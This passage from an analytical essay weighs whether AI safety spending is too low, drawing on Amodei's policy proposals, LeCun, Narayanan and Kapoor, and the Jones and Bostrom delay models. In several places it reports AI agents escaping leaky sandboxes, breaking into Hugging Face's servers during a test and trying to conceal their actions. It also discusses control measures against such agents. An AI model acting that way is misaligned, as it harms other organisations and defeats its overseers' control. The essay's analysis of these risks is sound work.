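In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed that labs give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. In the November essay, he suggests a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace at the frontier.

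Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes labs can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Company heads rarely ask for limits on their main business. Amodei knows what Anthropic could do with another year, and he would give up some sales to get it. But he could also gain from such a law. A speed limit hurts a leading lab less if it also slows the labs behind it, and a company that helps write the rules can shape them to fit what it already does.

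One way to test Amodei's sincerity is to look at what Anthropic has given up without being legally required to. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt it, which Mowshowitz summarises. They include deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. With that commitment gone, Amodei's promise to stop depends more on his word than on company policy.

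Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made. It supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocked many biology questions to prevent misuse, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. He said Calvin's points about compute and research described ordinary business, and defended the change to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, but thinks Anthropic can be the best available lab and still fall short of what the situation requires.

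Both lists cover whole decisions, most of them already made, so they don't show whether Anthropic should spend its next $10 million on safety or on something else. Amodei's main argument for staying in front is that a leading lab has more influence over other labs' behavior. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His argument can justify nearly any amount of spending on capabilities unless someone estimates how much influence each extra month of lead adds.

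The race explains why Amodei asks for a law limiting the speed of AI development instead of slowing down alone. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all labs would. The race is a weaker excuse for a small safety budget, because Amodei could order Anthropic to double safety's 6 percent share of its research compute by serving slightly fewer customers. That would reduce revenue but would not directly slow the company's capability research. His essays are therefore better evidence that he thinks AI is moving too fast than that he thinks safety research gets too little compute.

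## Could current safety effort already be enough, or too much?

Critics who think people exaggerate the dangers of AI rarely say how much safety effort would be right. Their arguments could support three conclusions: society already does about the right amount, it does too much, or more work of the present kind would achieve little. The third could be true even if there is a large shortfall in other kinds of safety work. If ten of a lab's teams run nearly identical tests, an eleventh would add almost nothing, but the lab may still need twice as many people guarding its servers.

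None of the critics discussed here has calculated a social optimum and found that current effort reaches it. They argue about inputs to that calculation, such as the size of the risk and the harm from delay.

### How unlikely would a catastrophe have to be?

Yann LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves gradually and in separate fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The writer Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that the labs have no idea how to build AI too capable for people to control. He writes that many key innovations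 are still missing and dismisses the idea that AI will supply them by improving itself.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi traces predictions of doom to a sequence of three events: AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethally wrong goals. All three happening is less likely than any one of them happening. If each event has a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.8 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it is about 0.01 percent.

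If the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $10 million each, an extra $10 billion of safety spending pays for itself when it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in a million. The table shows the level of risk below which the extra $10 billion isn't worth spending, under each of the three very different assumptions about what safety spending achieves.

| Whose assumption about effectiveness | Share of the risk that $10 billion removes | Break-even risk, counting only Americans | Break-even risk, counting everyone |
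|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1/8,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1/700 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Gan | 1/25 | 0.007% | 0.002% |

(The last column assumes that people everywhere value their lives in proportion to their incomes. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious values and steep discounting, every threshold would be about five times as high.)

The argument that the risk is too low to justify more spending is therefore coherent. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01 percent should oppose the extra $10 billion unless safety work is about as effective as Gan assumes. If Jones is right about effectiveness, even an American government that puts the risk at 2 percent should oppose it.

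But this case requires high confidence that the risk is very low. Suppose a planner is 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.01 percent, and gives a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent, the typical estimate among AI researchers. The weighted average is about 0.5 percent, which is above four of the six thresholds.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to averages like this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that car insurers can count past accidents, whereas estimates of AI risk are personal judgements with no comparable record behind them. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers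 in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

The comparison is a good argument for research. When the estimate was 2 percent, it made sense to pay for telescope time, but it was too early to evacuate anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice for AI. They oppose most restrictions on who can build powerful models but want more money for research on AI's risks, especially on neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

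They doubt a catastrophe mainly because organisations adopt technology step by step. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This argument is persuasive about products, but it does not cover what happens inside a lab. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them.

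Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the low-risk view, have since changed their position on this point and now want more safety effort, though of a different kind. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They call for investment in controlling AI agents, turning known methods into usable tools, and getting companies to adopt them. They also argue that the next dollar would do more good if spent on control, meaning limits on what an AI can do whatever its goals, than on alignment.

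The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment. This disagreement matters more for how to divide a safety budget than for whether to increase it.

LeCun's remarks can also support more effort. He told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". If cheap precautions would have worked and labs did not take them, the return on basic security is high. In Seoul he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. But aircraft makers and their regulators spend heavily to meet such standards, so the comparison doesn't show that AI needs less spending on safety.

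He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception matters because AI research is largely mathematics and software. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. This makes Newport's dismissal of self-improving AI less convincing, though it doesn't show that AI will become superintelligent.

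Many critics reject only the most extreme forecasts. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI could end the human species by 2030. But he sees many real risks and thinks the focus on doomsday has made things worse. A planner could agree with Marcus and still increase safety spending, because smaller disasters and extinction after 2030 also matter.

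### What labs gain from safety

Narayanan and Kapoor expect sales, reputation and the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful enough in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four companies, also became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. They may be right, but four companies are a small sample, and regulators, not customers, took away Cruise's licence.

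They also describe industries where the same pressures failed. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines neglected safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Social media companies had too little reason to worry about the effects of their feeds, partly because it is much harder to prove that a particular feed harmed a particular person than to trace the harm from a car crash. Harm from AI that gives wrong medical advice may be relatively easy to trace, like a car crash, while harm from AI that slowly erodes people's trust in the news looks more like the harm from social media.

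Private incentives to prevent disasters are weakest for the biggest ones, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If each life is valued at $10 million, a lab worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of the loss from a disaster that killed a million people. If everyone in the United States died, it could pay at most 0.03 percent, and there might be no survivors to sue it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a powerful enough company could cause civilisation to collapse before it faced any consequences in the market. They see such concentrated power as the bigger problem and would rather prevent it by spreading AI widely.

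A lab's leaders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But they would receive an unusually large share of the money and fame if things went well, and a founder might accept a 2 percent risk of death for a chance at that. The same decision would impose that risk on 8 billion other people, an expected 160 million deaths.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a test of how well private incentives work today. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that known control methods would have prevented it, and that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions. The victim was another company, which fits the externality argument. The public reaction was fierce, so OpenAI now has a stronger reason to prevent a repeat. Kapoor and Narayanan also want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits is weaker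 than it could be.

Private incentives may therefore work well for everyday errors, and can even lead to too much safety effort, as in Tsoy's model. But they protect poorly against disasters that would bankrupt a lab or kill its customers.

### When delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might help cure. If it can, slowing AI down to make it safer could lead to more deaths. Two economic models suggest that society should accept surprisingly large risks for this reason.

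Charles Jones published the first, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024, before his paper on safety spending. In the simplest version, from the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a risk of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society goes ahead. A 2 percent risk is as bad as losing 12 percent, so society stops immediately.

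In a richer version, the danger comes only once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk a planner would accept. θ again measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| θ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When θ is 2 or 3, a planner won't risk much just to make people richer. The planner will risk more for longer lives, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Jones assumes a death rate of 1 percent a year and discounts the future by another 1 percent, so a person's remaining life counts as 1 / 0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 / 0.015 ≈ 67 years. Giving up 50 years for a chance at 67 breaks even at a 25 percent risk of death, which accounts for most of the 29 and 26.5 percent in the table.

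These results depend on AI doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and they leave out safety work. Jones notes that investment in AI safety could lower the risk, and that it might be best to wait until the risk has fallen. Tom Houlden added safety progress in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported a coding error in his results on pausing, and said that a pause is worthwhile in some cases once the code is corrected.

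The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further than Jones. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. A choice between launching such an AI now and never launching it then favours launching if

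(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Society could also launch later, once the AI is safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay for a risk that falls by a tenth every year. The delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent or less, he would launch at once.

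Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. If future generations matter too, a longer delay is easier to justify, since extinction would prevent all of their lives. The forum version opens with a warning that the paper omits factors needed to decide what is best overall. A reply in the paper's online discussion, apparently by Bostrom, says he would not endorse counting only existing people as his final view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nevertheless calls the argument for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

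The model also overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold, a problem that doesn't depend on ethics. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young enough to survive the next decade. If we put actual death rates into his formula, the best delay with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth a year is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

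### Slowing down is not the same as spending more

Even on Bostrom's figures, the harm from delay is a weak argument against spending on safety. The table again starts with a 20 percent risk and discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, as Bostrom does in one version. We calculated the last two columns from his formulas.

| How fast safety work lowers the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Remaining years of life, discounted |
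|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | 20% | 26.0 |
| 10% a year | 2.6 years | 15% | 26.4 |
| 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3% | 29.7 |
| 90% a year | 1.3 years | 1% | 31.3 |

If safety improves by 10 percent a year, choosing the best launch date instead of launching immediately gains only 0.3 years of discounted life per person. Speeding up safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year gains 3.4 years without extra delay.

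A much smaller improvement, from 10 to 11 percent a year, would still gain 0.13 discounted years per person. At Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life, that is worth about $11 trillion to Americans alone. Nobody knows what such an improvement would cost, but worldwide spending on AI safety in 2026 was probably between $1 billion and $10 billion.

The more good AI could do, the more valuable it is to make AI safe. If people would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. If they would live only the usual 40, the same reduction adds less than five months. A planner who expects AI to cure ageing should therefore be less willing to delay the launch but more willing to spend money on safety.

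When the initial risk is low, Bostrom's assumptions imply that society should accept up to five months of delay to remove one percentage point of risk, or about a year and a half with actual death rates.

Much safety effort causes little or no delay. A foundation can pay for university research, and a lab can hire security staff or move compute from customers to safety research while its capability research continues. Testing a finished model for longer does delay AI's benefits, and so does limiting capability research. Someone convinced by Bostrom could argue that current testing periods are long enough and still want labs to triple their safety budgets.

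### Can safety work do harm?

Some safety work also makes AI more capable, as training models to follow instructions did, so it may help a lab build its next model sooner. Suppose a project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but also makes dangerous AI arrive earlier, and each month of lost preparation time adds 0.2 points. The project would still lower the risk by 0.8 points if dangerous AI arrived one month earlier, but would raise it by 0.2 points if dangerous AI arrived six months earlier.

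This is a good reason to prefer projects with few benefits for capabilities, but not to cut safety work in general. It also conflicts with the argument that delay leads to deaths, so a critic can't fully rely on both. Bostrom wants society to reach advanced AI quickly and pause just before using it fully, so in his view a safety project may be more valuable if it also speeds up development.

Labs may also respond to safer AI by taking more risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder argues that selfish actors would accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. If a lab releases any model with less than a 5 percent chance of causing disaster, a technique that halves the danger of every model lets it release one that used to carry a 9 percent risk. The public then faces a 4.5 percent risk from a model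 the lab would otherwise have held back. In Gan's race model, by contrast, the labs' extra speed cancels only about a quarter of the benefit of more safety research. Binder's argument mainly shows that safety techniques work better with a limit on the risk that labs may take.

Safety rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would have taken about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but nearly 5 percent of MiniMax's. If rules that require such programmes drive out smaller labs, more products will depend on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in one widely used model could then expose every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. They add that only people inside those few companies would have the access needed for good safety research.

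Having fewer labs could also make a race less reckless, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. Small firms bear a cost either way, but regulators can avoid most of it by applying the expensive rules only to labs above a certain size. Public funding for safety research doesn't impose this cost.

False assurance is the most serious of these dangers because it can make safety spending a reason to release a dangerous model. Bostrom imagines a test that a model fails with probability equal to its true risk. Suppose a lab thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. If the model passes one test, the lab should lower its estimate to 20 percent, and after a second pass to 12 percent. But if both tests have the same blind spot, the second pass adds no information, so the estimate should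 stay at 20 percent.

Regulation can have a similar effect. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could produce "safety theater", in which box-ticking slows useful products and crowds out work that reduces the real risks. His warning is about pauses and the rules that come with them, but a legal minimum for safety spending could fail the same way if labs met it with reports that nobody reads.

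These problems are the best evidence that more of the same kind of safety work could achieve little. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about training models to refuse dangerous requests. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they want the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and in the checks that companies make before selling dangerous biological materials. If they are right, labs may already do enough refusal training, while banks, hospitals and governments do too little to prepare for attacks. Society would still be doing too little about safety, but a larger safety budget at the labs wouldn't fix that.

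### Money now or money later

The models that worry people most don't exist yet, so some of today's research may turn out to be about the wrong kind of system. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready for use, because researchers could then study that system and get help from it. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of a few months or years once the system is ready.

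A donor who accepts this might save money for the windfall. Interest alone is a weak reason to wait, since $100 million at 5 percent a year grows to only $110 million in two years. A stronger reason is that better AI could let each dollar buy much more research. In Gan's model of safety compute, late spending is better only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive. AI agents might well achieve that on problems that a computer can score.

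But the field can't expand quickly on short notice. The number of technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year until 2025, and at that rate it would grow by only about 5 percent during a three-month pause. New researchers need training, and tests that a clever model can't cheat may take years to develop. A lab would also have to pause long enough to use Bostrom's windfall. He notes that the leading labs are at most a few months apart, so a lab that pauses alone may soon have to choose between finishing its safety work and staying ahead.

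Kapoor and Narayanan's latest essay gives some support to waiting for better evidence. They think dangers tend to appear gradually, and point out that OpenAI's agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at concealing what they did. Such an early warning lets society spend money on a danger it has seen. But they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. If the next warning comes only months before a serious attack, it will help mainly those who have already prepared.

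The case for waiting is stronger for money than for computing time. A foundation can invest its money and spend it in 2028, but a lab can't store this week's unused computing time. Research on today's agents also has some immediate value, since those agents have already broken into other companies' systems. It makes sense for a foundation to pay now to train researchers and build tests, and to keep part of its money for AI agents and computing time, which it can buy quickly once it knows which problems matter.
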